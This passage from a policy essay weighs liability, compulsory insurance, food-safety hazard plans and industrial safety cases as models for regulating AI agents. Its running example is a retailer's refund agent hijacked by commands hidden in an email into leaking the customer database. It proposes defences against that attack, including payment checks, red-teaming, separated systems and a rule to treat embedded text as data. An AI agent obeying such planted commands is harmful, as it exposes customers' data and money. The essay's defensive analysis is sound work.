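Suppose hidden commands in an email make the retailer's agent send the whole customer database to a stranger. The developer trained a model that obeyed the commands, and the retailer let the agent read every customer's record when it needed only one at a time. If the law held only one of them liable, the other would have less reason to prevent such leaks, whether by making the model resist hidden commands or by restricting the agent's access.

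A court could let customers recover the full amount from either company and leave the two to divide the cost. Customers would then get their money even if the retailer went bankrupt. The division might still be unfair, because a small retailer has little power to negotiate its contract with a large AI company. A fair division also requires evidence of what the agent did and why. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require systems that make an agent's actions traceable, so that courts do not have to improvise after harm occurs.

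EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. Under the directive, a person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so a customer whose refund went to a thief would need to rely on some other law.

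### Compulsory insurance

Even a perfect division of liability would not help victims if neither company could pay. A government could require firms to carry liability insurance before they release or use a dangerous agent, as many countries require of drivers. The insurer would have enough money to compensate victims, and could charge lower premiums to firms that took more care.

The amount of insurance matters. The table uses the earlier example of a company with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing $10 billion of harm. It assumes that the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay, knows how well the safeguard works, and adjusts the premium to match. The rows with insurance exclude the company's own assets.

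| Money available to victims | Expected payment per year | Saving from halving the risk | Does a $1 million safeguard pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own $100 million | $100,000 | $50,000 | No |
| $1 billion of insurance | $1 million | $500,000 | No |
| $10 billion of insurance | $10 million | $5 million | Yes |

Requiring the company to buy $1 billion of insurance would give victims ten times as much money, but the company would still not buy the safeguard. The required cover would have to be about $2 billion before it did.

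The most serious objection is that insurers do not know the risk. They set car premiums using millions of past accidents, but AI catastrophes have no such record. Suppose an insurer followed 20 developers for ten years, or 200 developer-years, and saw no catastrophe. By the formula for clean trials, each developer's yearly risk could still be as high as 1.5 percent, which is 15 times the figure in the example. A fair premium for $10 billion of cover might then be as much as $150 million a year. Charging too little could bankrupt the insurer, while charging too much could drive safe firms out of business.

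Agents also tend to share faults, since most run on one of three families of models. A flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day, whereas one driver's crash does not usually cause others. Insurers are already cautious. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm caused by generative AI.

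Insurance can also make firms more careless, because a firm has less reason to prevent harm when somebody else pays for it, unless the insurer can tell whether the firm is taking precautions. Insurers often deal with this by requiring particular controls. Those requirements might become a private list of prescriptive rules, which could go out of date just as a government's list could. Small deployers might also be unable to afford the premiums, even if their agents posed little risk. A government could reduce that burden by requiring insurance only for agents with dangerous abilities or access.

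Nuclear power offers a precedent for covering harms too large for one insurer. Each large American nuclear plant must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident caused more damage than that, the operators of all the plants would contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The operators therefore have some reason to care about one another's safety. But the law caps their liability at roughly that total, so victims or taxpayers would bear any further loss. A similar fund for AI would have far fewer contributors if only the leading developers paid into it.

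Weil (2026) calls for changes that would make AI companies liable for catastrophic risks in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*. Weil's earlier article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposes that courts deter uninsurable disasters by adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have become a catastrophe. The added damages would reflect the larger risk.

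In the example, suppose there are 200 such near misses for every catastrophe, or one every five years on average. Charging the company $50 million for each would cost it an expected $10 million a year, which it could afford and which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe. The safeguard would then be worth buying, provided it reduced near misses as well as catastrophes.

However, the court would have to estimate how close each incident came to disaster, with little more evidence than the insurers have. The company could also avoid $50 million in damages by concealing a near miss, so lawmakers would probably need to pair the damages with a duty to report incidents and a heavier penalty for hiding one.

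## Required hazard plans in food safety

Regulators can also require firms to plan against harm, as they do with food companies. These companies must use Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a method that dates from the early American space program, according to Food Safety Magazine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required it for seafood in 1995 and for juice in 2001, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) required it for meat and poultry in 1996.

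### A hazard plan for apple juice

Suppose a company makes bottled apple juice. It first lists what could harm a customer. Apples that fell where animals graze may carry the bacterium *E. coli*, moldy apples may contain a toxin called patulin, and a bottle may break on the line. The company then judges how likely and serious each hazard is and decides which ones its hazard plan must control.

It then looks for critical control points, the steps where it can prevent or remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. For *E. coli*, the obvious step is pasteurization, which heats the juice. For patulin, it is sorting, when workers throw out rotten apples before pressing.

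Each critical control point needs a critical limit, such as keeping all the juice at 160°F or above for at least six seconds. An instrument monitors the temperature and the flow. If the temperature drops to 155°F, a valve sends the juice back for reheating. The company also has to find the cause and deal with any underheated juice that got through. Staff regularly check the thermometer against a more accurate one, and a trained person reviews the records.

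This is management-based regulation, since the company chooses its own control points and limits. The juice rule also sets a performance standard. Processors must reduce the most resistant pathogens 100,000-fold, as Just Food reported. If the untreated juice had 1,000 bacteria per liter, the treated juice could have only one per 100 liters. The company may use heat or any other treatment that achieves this reduction.

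### What meat inspectors could not see

American meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight, touch and smell. This could reveal a diseased animal or visible dirt, but not bacteria on meat that looked healthy. In 1993 undercooked hamburgers from a fast-food chain infected more than 700 people in four western states with a dangerous strain called *E. coli* O157:H7, and four children died. Ground beef is especially risky because one hamburger can contain meat from many carcasses, and grinding moves bacteria from the surface to the middle, where light cooking may not kill them (Crutchfield, Buzby and colleagues, 1997, *An Economic Assessment of Food Safety Regulations*).

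The government responded first with tests. In October 1994, USDA announced that it would test 5,000 samples of raw ground beef and treat any containing the strain as "adulterated", which makes meat illegal to sell. In *My Favorite Case*, an account of the industry's failed challenge to this policy, the food-poisoning lawyer Marler credits it with preventing many illnesses and deaths.

The 1996 rule went much further and required every meat and poultry plant under federal inspection to write sanitation procedures and a HACCP plan. Slaughterhouses had to test for ordinary *E. coli*, a sign of fecal contamination, and USDA tested raw products against limits on *Salmonella*. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the part of USDA that inspects meat, phased in the rule by January 2000. Its inspectors still examined carcasses but also had to check plans and records.

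### Illnesses from juice

The best estimate of a HACCP rule's effect on health is for the juice rule. *The Economic Impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) used official food poisoning data from 1998 to 2008 to compare the change in juice-related illnesses after the rule with the change in illnesses from other foods over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that juice-related illnesses would have followed the same trend as illnesses from other foods without the rule. On that assumption, the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year.

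FDA had expected the rule to cost $23 million a year once it was running, or between $45,000 and $50,000 for each of those illnesses. The actual cost per illness may be lower, because most food poisoning never reaches official statistics. Crutchfield and colleagues cite an average of about 18,000 reported cases a year in the mid-1980s, compared with an estimated 6.5 million to 33 million actual cases. Minor and Parrett conclude that the benefits compare favorably with the costs.

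It is harder to tell what produced the benefits. A company that had never pasteurized its juice now needed pasteurization or something equally effective, and that change alone could account for the whole reduction. The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, testimony to the US Senate by a critic of food regulation, says, "The solution was not HACCP, it was pasteurization." An association of food processors also favored the more direct rule, telling FDA in 2001 that requiring pasteurization or an equivalent would work better than simply requiring HACCP plans.

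Labels may have helped too. Buzby and Crutchfield's *New Juice Regulations Underway* describes a separate rule, completed in July 1998, that required warnings on untreated juice. Some customers presumably stopped buying it, and some companies may have started pasteurizing to avoid the label.

An earlier study by the same economists gives another reason to doubt the juice estimate. *A Retrospective Review of the Economic Impact* (Minor and Parrett, 2016) applied the same method to an FDA rule on *Salmonella* in eggs and found 308 to 434 fewer illnesses a year. But FDA had only proposed the rule when the data ended, and did not make it final until 2009. Egg producers may have improved their farms early because they expected the rule. Or the method may credit regulations with improvements that would have happened anyway, in which case the juice estimate could be too high.

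### Contamination, costs and closures in the meat industry

Contamination fell after the meat and poultry rule took effect. About 20 percent of chicken carcasses tested positive for *Salmonella* in a national survey before the rule, compared with about 11 percent in the first year of testing under it. But by 2005 the figure had risen to about 16 percent, even though every plant still had a HACCP plan. FSIS chose which plants to test partly to check on compliance, so these figures are an imperfect estimate of the national average.

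Even a lasting fall would not show that the hazard plans worked, because the same rule also introduced sanitation procedures and *Salmonella* limits, and the ban on *E. coli* O157:H7 in ground beef had started two years earlier. Nearly all plants had to comply with the rule within a few years, which left few similar plants without hazard plans for comparison.

USDA economists Crutchfield and colleagues forecast that the rule would bring benefits of between $1.9 billion and $171.8 billion over 20 years. Much of that range came from their assumptions about how much the rule would cut contamination, which ran from 20 percent to 90 percent. According to the Mercatus Center, USDA admitted that it was "without the knowledge to predict the effectiveness" of its requirements.

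FSIS also underestimated the cost. It expected the industry to spend between $1.1 billion and $1.3 billion over 20 years. A later USDA survey found that plants were spending about $380 million a year to comply, on top of $570 million in long-term investments. At that rate, annual spending alone would pass the 20-year forecast in under four years. The plants reported their own costs and may have included measures they would have taken anyway. They also said they had invested another $360 million in safety measures that the rule did not require, so regulation was not their only reason to spend.

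Crutchfield and colleagues expected small plants to bear proportionally higher costs, because writing a plan costs about the same whatever a plant's output. A hypothetical plan that costs $20,000 a year to maintain would add 2 cents a pound at a plant that produces a million pounds a year, but only 0.02 cents at one that produces 100 million. Economists who followed slaughterhouses through the phase-in found that the smallest were the most likely to close. Small plants were already closing before the rule, so it probably caused only some of the closures.

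### Supreme Beef and the *Salmonella* limits

The *Salmonella* limits were supposed to show whether the plans worked. FSIS set each product's limit at the national average, so no more than 7.5 percent of ground beef samples could test positive. A plant that failed three rounds of tests would lose its inspectors, and without inspection it could not legally sell meat.

Supreme Beef, a Texas company that ground beef, adopted a HACCP plan in June 1998. In the first round of tests, 47 percent of its samples contained *Salmonella*. In the second round, 20.8 percent did, although Supreme said its own tests of matching samples had found *Salmonella* in only 7.5 percent. When the company was about to fail a third round, FSIS moved to withdraw its inspectors, and Supreme sued.

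Supreme argued that the bacteria had arrived in the beef trimmings it bought from other companies, and in December 2001 a federal appeals court ruled in its favor. *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (Higginbotham, 2001) held that the law allowed USDA to act against insanitary conditions inside a plant, but not to regulate the raw materials that came in. FSIS had tested only the finished meat, so it could not tell how much contamination the plant had added.

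After the court's decision, USDA could still measure *Salmonella*, and FSIS could still act against a plant for poor sanitation or an inadequate HACCP plan, but it could no longer shut a plant down simply for failing the tests. Frontline's *Supreme Beef v. USDA* notes that some people considered the decision a serious blow to the reforms that followed the 1993 outbreak.

FSIS kept testing and relied on publicity and closer inspection instead. FSIS's *Performance Standards Salmonella Verification Program for Raw Poultry Products* lists limits announced in 2016, which allow no more than 5 of 51 chicken carcasses or 13 of 52 ground chicken samples to test positive for Salmonella over a year. FSIS publishes which plants pass and fail, and examines the food safety systems of failing plants more thoroughly.

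FSIS's *Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products* (2024) concluded that the limits had reduced the share of contaminated products but had "yet to have an observable impact on human illness rates". *Salmonella* from all sources still caused an estimated 1.3 million illnesses a year, about the same rate as two decades earlier.

One reason may be that the limits did not account for how dangerous the contamination was. A sample counted as positive whether it contained a few bacteria or thousands, and whatever their type, although some types are much more dangerous than others. A plant could pass more often by eliminating light contamination without making its most dangerous meat any safer.

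Total illness is a crude measure of poultry safety because *Salmonella* comes from many foods. The National Chicken Council's *NCC Comments to Docket No. FSIS 2023 0028* (2025) maintains that illnesses per pound of chicken eaten have fallen dramatically, which is possible even if total illnesses have not, provided Americans are eating more chicken. At a public meeting in January 2026, a scientist from the advocacy group Consumer Reports said that total poultry infections had risen steadily for a decade (Henderson, 2026, in *Support for USDA-FSIS' Withdrawn Regulatory Framework for Salmonella in Poultry*).

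In August 2024 FSIS proposed barring the sale of any batch of raw chicken or ground turkey whose sample contained both at least 10 *Salmonella* bacteria per gram or milliliter and any detectable amount of a listed dangerous type. The agency received 7,089 comments, many about its legal authority and the burden on small firms, and withdrew the proposal in April 2025 for further study, according to its Federal Register notice (2025).

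A narrower limit has also stalled. FSIS's *Salmonella Not Ready-To-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2024) declared frozen stuffed chicken adulterated if it contained one or more *Salmonella* bacteria per gram. These products often look cooked but are raw inside. FSIS planned to test the chicken that goes into them, but postponed the testing twice, the second time with no new date. FSIS's *Delayed Verification Sampling of Not Ready-to-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2025) cites false positives as the reason. A sample with 0.9 bacteria per gram, just under the limit, had a 75 percent chance of failing the planned test, and a sample with 0.5 had a 40 percent chance.

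Consumer Reports disputes that explanation in its *USDA Letter on NRTE Breaded Stuffed Chicken* (2026). FSIS had itself identified a validated commercial test in 2024, and Consumer Reports asks for the data behind the agency's change of position.

The latest federal effort is a voluntary program that FSIS announced in June 2026. Poultry plants that join either measure *Salmonella* at several points on the production line or add a proven control for it to their HACCP plans. In return, FSIS may judge them on as little as 13 weeks of tests instead of 52, and they can apply to take fewer samples of some kinds, according to Food Safety Magazine's *USDA-FSIS Announces Pilot Program to Evaluate Salmonella Control Strategies in Raw Poultry* (2026). The program might reveal problems sooner and show which controls work. Marler, in *USDA/FSIS Would Rather Measure Salmonella Than Call It What It Is*,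 complains that it "measures" but "does not decide". A plant that exceeds the *Salmonella* limits can still legally sell its raw chicken.

### Good paperwork at two dangerous plants

In September 2005 an outbreak of *E. coli* O157 in South Wales made 157 people ill, most of them schoolchildren. A five-year-old boy, Mason Jones, died. The bacteria came from cooked meat that a butcher, William Tudor, supplied for school meals. Tudor's business had used the same vacuum-packing machine for raw and cooked meat.

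Tudor had a HACCP plan, and the local council's inspectors visited regularly. A public inquiry led by the microbiologist Hugh Pennington reported in 2009 that Tudor had falsified records and lied to the inspectors. It also criticized the inspectors for not properly checking how the business managed food safety. They had known about the shared machine and accepted Tudor's explanation that it was temporary. They should have been suspicious, because the plan did not match what was happening in the building.

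Pennington's inquiry recommended that inspectors normally arrive unannounced and talk to employees on every visit. It still supported HACCP and wanted more help for small businesses to use it. After a hazard plan failed and a vacuum packer spread the bacteria, Britain's Food Standards Agency went further in 2011 with a simple prescriptive rule, telling businesses never to use the same vacuum packer for raw and ready-to-eat food.

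The Peanut Corporation of America deceived its customers as well as officials. *Salmonella* in its peanut products made more than 700 Americans ill in 2008 and 2009, and nine people died. In 2008 a private auditor had rated its Georgia plant "superior". The company paid for the audit and knew when the auditor was coming. The auditor specialized in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts could easily carry *Salmonella*, and the audit did not require him to test for it.

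Peanut Corporation's own tests had repeatedly found *Salmonella*, but it shipped the products anyway and sometimes faked the certificates that customers relied on. Nestlé had sent its own inspectors to the company's plants years earlier and refused to buy from them. A bad supplier would have hurt Nestlé, whereas the auditor worked for the supplier.

American law did not require peanut plants to have HACCP plans at the time, so this case is better evidence about audits than about plans. In 2011 Congress extended similar planning requirements to most food plants and gave the FDA the power to order recalls. In 2015 a court sentenced the company's former chief executive, Stewart Parnell, to 28 years in prison. The threat of such a penalty had not deterred him, though few food executives had ever faced one.

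Inspectors can also find problems and fail to act on them. In 2024, deli meat from a Boar's Head plant in Virginia caused a *Listeria* outbreak that killed ten people. Inspectors had repeatedly recorded mold, insects and dirty equipment there during the previous two years. USDA is now extending an in-plant sampling program nationwide, according to Food Safety Magazine's *USDA-FSIS to Roll Out Listeria Environmental Sampling Program Nationwide at RTE Facilities*. It will also do more testing at stores that slice deli meat, according to Beach (2026) in *USDA to Expand Testing at Deli Counters*.

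### A hazard plan for the retailer's agent

The retailer could write a good HACCP plan for refunds. The hazard is an email with hidden commands, and the critical control point is the payment software, because every refund has to pass through it. One critical limit might be that no refund exceeds the price of the order or goes to a card other than the one the customer used. The software can check both conditions. If a payment fails the check, the retailer holds it, disables the payment tool and looks for similar payments that got through earlier.

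Other hazards have no such control point. The Mercatus Center gives the example of raw oysters, which customers eat without the cooking that would kill bacteria. Illnesses from oysters nearly doubled by 2011, even though seafood companies had been required to use HACCP since the 1990s. The increase alone does not prove that HACCP was useless, since other things may have changed, but a plan cannot control a hazard that no available step removes. An agent that reads strangers' emails poses a similar problem. It has to read the text to do its job, and nobody has an equivalent of pasteurization that makes hostile text harmless.

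The biggest difference from AI agents is that food hazards are relatively few and well understood. Crutchfield and colleagues listed seven major microbes and estimated the illnesses and deaths each caused. Scientists know what temperature kills *E. coli* in apple juice, and the same temperature will almost certainly work next year. People who attack AI agents, however, study the defenses and change their methods. A filter that blocked 99,999 of 100,000 known hostile emails would match the juice standard numerically, yet it might miss every email that used a new trick. A new model can also have abilities, and therefore create hazards, that the retailer's original analysis did not cover.

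A plan for an agent therefore needs stronger evidence that its controls work. FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026) describes two parts to validating a control in a poultry plant. The plant must have scientific or technical support that the control works under stated conditions, and it must show that it can achieve the same result in its own building. The developer could supply the first part for the retailer by testing how well the model resists hidden commands. The retailer would supply the second by attacking its own agent, using test accounts but the agent's real tools and permissions. It would have to repeat this when the model changed.

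If the retailer's agent fails a government test, the retailer may argue that the fault came with the model it rents, just as Supreme Beef blamed the beef it bought. Even if the retailer is right, its customers may still be unprotected. A law on agents should therefore give the regulator clear authority over both the retailer and the model's supplier. Testing the model alone and then the finished agent would help show which company introduced the problem.

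Numerical limits need a margin for the same reason the stuffed-chicken test did. If more than 3 errors in 300 refund decisions meant failure, a retailer with a true error rate of 0.9 percent would fail about 29 percent of the time, despite complying with the 1 percent limit. The regulator could take a larger sample when the first result is close to the limit, which is much easier with refund records than with raw chicken.

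The vacuum packer example suggests a prescriptive rule that might be worth adding. Food businesses keep raw meat away from cooked meat because they cannot assume raw meat is clean. The retailer could similarly stop one agent from both reading customers' emails and controlling payments. A first model would read the email and pass on only an order number and a reason chosen from a fixed list. A second system would decide on the refund without seeing the email. A dishonest customer could still lie about the kettle, but commands hidden in the email would never reach the system that controls payments.

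## Required management systems and safety cases in process safety

Refineries, chemical plants and oil platforms also have to plan for hazards, but their worst accidents are much rarer than food poisoning and can kill everyone on site. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases, as opposed to preventing everyday injuries such as falls and crushed fingers. A firm can be good at one and bad at the other. When the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people, managers were visiting partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work.

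The retailer's closest equivalent is a hijacked agent that leaks the whole customer database. American law requires chemical plants to analyze and manage their hazards. For offshore oil and gas, Britain also requires operators to convince a regulator that their analysis is sound.

### Hazard analysis and management of change

In 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. After Bhopal and several explosions at American plants, Congress ordered two rules in 1990. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued one in 1992 to protect workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency issued the other in 1996 to protect people living nearby. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) classifies the law behind the second rule as a management-based strategy.

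Both rules require a hazard analysis. A team that includes someone experienced in the process works through the plant, asking what could go wrong at each point. If the cooling water to a reactor stopped, for example, the reactor might overheat and burst. The team lists the existing safeguards, such as an alarm and a pressure relief valve, and recommends more if those seem too weak. The firm must resolve each recommendation and update the analysis at least every five years. No official has to approve the analysis before the plant starts up.

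A plant can change a lot in five years. In 1974 a chemical works at Flixborough, England, removed a cracked reactor from a row of six and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe. Nobody properly calculated the forces on the pipe, and the only drawing was a chalk sketch on the workshop floor. Two months later the pipe failed, causing an explosion that killed 28 people.

OSHA's rule deals with this through a procedure called management of change. A firm must review any change to its chemicals, equipment or procedures before making it, unless the change is a "replacement in kind", such as a new pump built to the same specification as the old one. The review covers the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who must authorize it. The firm must also train the affected workers before restarting the process. At Flixborough,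 a review like this might have led someone to ask who had checked the pipe. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* lists missing or ignored procedures of this kind among the common failings in dangerous industries.

### Replacing the model inside the refund agent

Suppose the developer tells the retailer that it will withdraw the agent's current model in 60 days. The new model costs the same, accepts the same instructions and returns answers in the same format. A new pump that matches the old one's specification is a replacement in kind, because the specification covers nearly everything that matters about a pump. Nobody can write a specification of how a model will respond to every email, so the retailer should review each new version as a change.

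| What OSHA's rule asks about a change | What the retailer might write |
|---|---|
| What is the technical reason? | The developer is withdrawing the old model. The new one can also read photographs of damaged goods. |
| How does it affect safety? | A photograph is a new place to hide commands. We will attack the agent with hostile emails and images, using test accounts but its real tools. |
| Do instructions need to change? | Yes. The agent must treat any text in a photograph as part of the customer's claim and never as an order. |
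| How long will it last? | For two weeks the agent may refund no more than $50 without approval, and we will keep the old model ready. After that the change is permanent. |
| Who must authorize it? | The head of payments, who did not build the agent. |
| Who needs training? | Customer service staff, who must know what has changed and how to switch the agent off. |

The retailer also needs to know whether the new model makes more ordinary mistakes. If the old model gets 1 percent of refund decisions wrong and the new one gets 2 percent wrong, a sample of 300 decisions from each would contain about three and six errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A better test is to run 5,000 past emails through both models and have staff check only the cases where the two disagree. At those error rates, staff would check at most about 150 cases instead of all 10,000 decisions. They would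 miss mistakes that both models made, but those don't affect which model makes more.

A new tool, a higher card limit or a rewritten instruction can matter as much as a new model. But if every small edit needed six answers and a signature, managers would soon sign without reading. The retailer could run automatic tests after a change of wording and save the full review for new models, tools and permissions. As with the European trading rules, the review works only if the developer gives notice of a new model.

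### Piper Alpha and the British safety case

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform off the coast of Scotland. On July 6, 1988, the day crew removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night crew did not know the valve was missing and started the pump. Gas escaped and exploded, the fire burst the large gas pipelines connected to the platform, and 167 people died. Piper Alpha had a written permit system to keep workers from starting equipment under repair, but they did not follow it consistently.

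Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, recommended in 1990 that Britain rely less on detailed offshore rules and make each operator write a safety case, a documented argument that a particular installation is safe enough to operate. Norway had moved in the same direction after a floating rig capsized in 1980, killing 123 people.

A safety case makes claims, supports them with evidence, and explains why the evidence is good enough. Suppose an operator claims that all 100 people on an offshore platform could escape a fire. They would normally leave by helicopter, but smoke or a storm might prevent that. The operator therefore argues that they could escape by lifeboat even if the fire blocked some of the boats. As evidence, it provides the number of lifeboat places, evacuation drill times and a calculation of how quickly smoke would spread.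 Official British guidance suggests enclosed lifeboats with room for 150 percent of the people on board, unless the operator can justify another number.

The evidence may show that the claim is false. If people take 25 minutes to reach the boats and smoke would fill the corridor in 15, the operator has to protect the corridor or build another route. The operator must reduce each risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which in British law means adding a safeguard unless the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

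The whole document covers many such hazards and usually runs to several hundred pages, according to officials and industry representatives who briefed the National Academies. The operator must consult workers' safety representatives, then submit the case to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE's specialists ask for more detail, challenge weak reasoning and suggest improvements. The installation cannot operate until HSE accepts the case. The operator must review it thoroughly at least every five years and submit proposed changes.

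Once HSE accepts the safety case, the operator has to do what it promised there. An operator that promised monthly evacuation drills and stops holding them has broken the law, even if nobody gets hurt. An accident does not in itself breach the safety case rules. These rules are therefore management-based. More specific rules and guidance apply alongside them.

### Pollution plans and workplace safety programs

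Some of the best evidence on required planning comes from pollution, because chemical releases are frequent enough for researchers to count. Fourteen American states had planning laws like the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared changes at about 31,000 manufacturing plants, some covered by these laws and some not. The covered plants cut their toxic releases by more pounds and were more likely to adopt methods that created less pollution in the first place.

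This supports the theory that a firm made to look for improvements will find some worth adopting. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also found strong evidence that pollution-prevention programs can affect releases. But plants report their own releases, so some of the changes might be in reporting rather than in pollution. Closer monitoring could make reported releases go up or down, according to the study. There is also less reason to expect the same benefit for catastrophes, because wasting fewer chemicals saves a plant money every month, but its managers may never know if they have prevented an explosion.

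Evidence from California shows how much the effect of required safety programs depends on inspection. Since 1991 the state has required every employer to have an injury prevention program that includes looking for hazards, fixing them, training workers and investigating accidents. The research organization RAND published the first evaluation of the rule in 2012. Safety+Health's *California's IIPP reduces injuries among cited employers* reports that injury rates fell by at least 20 percent over the next two years at firms that inspectors had cited for failing to take these specific steps.

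Inspectors cited such failures in only about 5 percent of inspections. In another 20 percent, they cited the employer only for lacking a written program, and the average penalty was $150. EHS Today's *Adequate Enforcement of Cal-OSHA's I2P2 Can Reduce Injuries* reports that John Mendeloff, the study's lead author, thought the rule had a limited effect mainly because inspectors often looked no further than the document. First-time inspections found violations as often in 2007 as in 1993, and RAND found no evidence that the rule had reduced workplace deaths statewide.

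The 20 percent figure may overstate the benefit of a citation. Inspectors often visit after an accident, and a firm that has had an unusually bad year will probably have a better year next, whatever the inspector does. RAND compared the cited firms with other inspected firms, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. The fall amounted to about one fewer injury a year at a workplace with 100 employees.

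A Pennsylvania study found a similar difference between having a program and running it well. The state gave firms a 5 percent discount on workers' compensation insurance if they set up a safety committee of managers and workers. Liu, Burns and colleagues (2008), in *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, found that joining the program made no difference to injury rates, but that among audited firms, those that followed its requirements better also did better on injuries. Well-run firms may simply be better at both committees and safety, so the committees may not explain the whole difference.

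RAND recommended that inspectors start with an injury or a violation and ask why the firm's program did not prevent it. An inspector could do the same with the retailer's agent by choosing ten wrong refunds and asking which control should have caught each one. The answers would be much harder to copy from a template than a written plan.

### Whether the North Sea is safer than the Gulf of Mexico

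After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, many people wanted the United States to adopt the British safety case. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report—2* (2011) summarizes a presidential commission's comparison of offshore deaths per hour worked, which used three sources of data. For 2004 to 2009, the death rate off North America was nearly four times Europe's in one source, and the rate off the United States was five times Europe's in another. In the third, the American rate for 2007 to 2009 was eight times Europe's.

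These differences are large, but the two industries do different work. The Gulf has more and generally smaller installations, workers travel between them many times more often, and there is more boat traffic. The data can also cover different accidents. In figures the National Academies collected, Britain averaged about 0.7 offshore deaths a year from 2007 to 2015, or roughly six in total, while the United States averaged nearly four a year from 2009 to 2016. Only the American figures include helicopter crashes. A helicopter crash off Scotland in April 2009 killed 16 people, and including it would have more than tripled the British total.

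Results also vary by period. An older article, Offshore's *SAFETY*, reviewed ten years of statistics and found the two regions' safety records fairly similar. Vinnem (2023), in *Worldwide improvement in offshore risk levels*, reported that fatal accidents had become much rarer and that several years often passed between them in the North Sea. If safety has improved worldwide, some of the North Sea's progress probably came from better equipment and practices that do not depend on a safety case.

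Most importantly, comparing deaths in ordinary years is a poor way to judge the risk of disasters. The National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023) notes that several major offshore disasters occurred up to 1989, then none for 20 years, then two within eight months. Officials, companies and union representatives in Britain and Norway told the National Academies that their systems had reduced the risk of a major accident, but admitted that this was hard to measure. They may be right, but the death rates are consistent with a large benefit from safety cases, a small one or none.

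### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod military surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in midair. All 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when escaped fuel touched a very hot pipe. For the Nimrod, the Ministry of Defence already had a safety case that had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

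Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the verdict that the Nimrod's safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". Its writers treated the work as a paperwork exercise because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was safe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified.

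Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* points out that a suitable assessment would have found the risks introduced by modifications to the aircraft, including the midair refueling equipment. The 30 years of safe flying were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the aircraft had changed during that time. A developer could make the same mistake by citing the good record of earlier models as evidence that a new one is safe.

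Haddon-Cave also found common faults in the ministry's other safety cases. Many were too long, and some existed only to satisfy a requirement. Others set out to prove a conclusion their writers had already reached, or went unused after completion. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and rename them "risk cases". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes him as stressing that they "are about managing risk, not assuming safety".

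The Nimrod case is weaker evidence against the offshore system because Nimrod had no equivalent of HSE. The Ministry of Defence both operated the aircraft and judged whether they were safe, with advice from a contractor that failed to challenge the work properly. The ministry later set up a separate Military Aviation Authority. Still, the review shows that a long document can make people feel safer without giving them any accurate information about the danger.

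### Bias in arguing that a system is safe

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the engineer Nancy Leveson argues that even careful people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Leveson would prefer engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a good hazard analysis, and also objects that there is little evidence that safety cases work.

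Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, agrees that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, citing research indicating that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce one without it. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists other common criticisms, including that writers get too little guidance on building a good argument and that safety cases express uncertainty poorly.

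Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, replied in 2020 that some of the criticisms rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only after finishing a system. They consider confirmation bias a credible concern, but argue that the demand for proof applies to every safety activity and that few of the alternatives have better evidence. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 discussion among safety engineers, one participant reported seeing no systematic bias in assessors who worked with safety cases. The participant also said that companies submit the same arguments about the same equipment to regulators with and without safety case systems. This is one person's experience, and it concerns the people who assess safety cases more than those who write them.

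The defenders' point about proof is fair, but it gives a government no positive reason to require safety cases. The stronger reason is that a safety case gives a regulator specific claims to challenge. If a developer claims that hidden commands cannot make its model leak data, the regulator can ask which attacks the developer tried, who tried them and what result would have changed its mind. A developer could submit a list of completed tests without answering those questions.

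Confirmation bias might be especially strong at an AI company that has spent heavily on training a model and announced a release date. To counter it, a separate team could write the case against release, with access to the same evidence and a bonus that does not depend on the launch. The regulator would then read both cases. This would cost more, and both teams might still share the company's assumptions, but it would be harder to leave 40 percent of the hazards open without anyone mentioning it.

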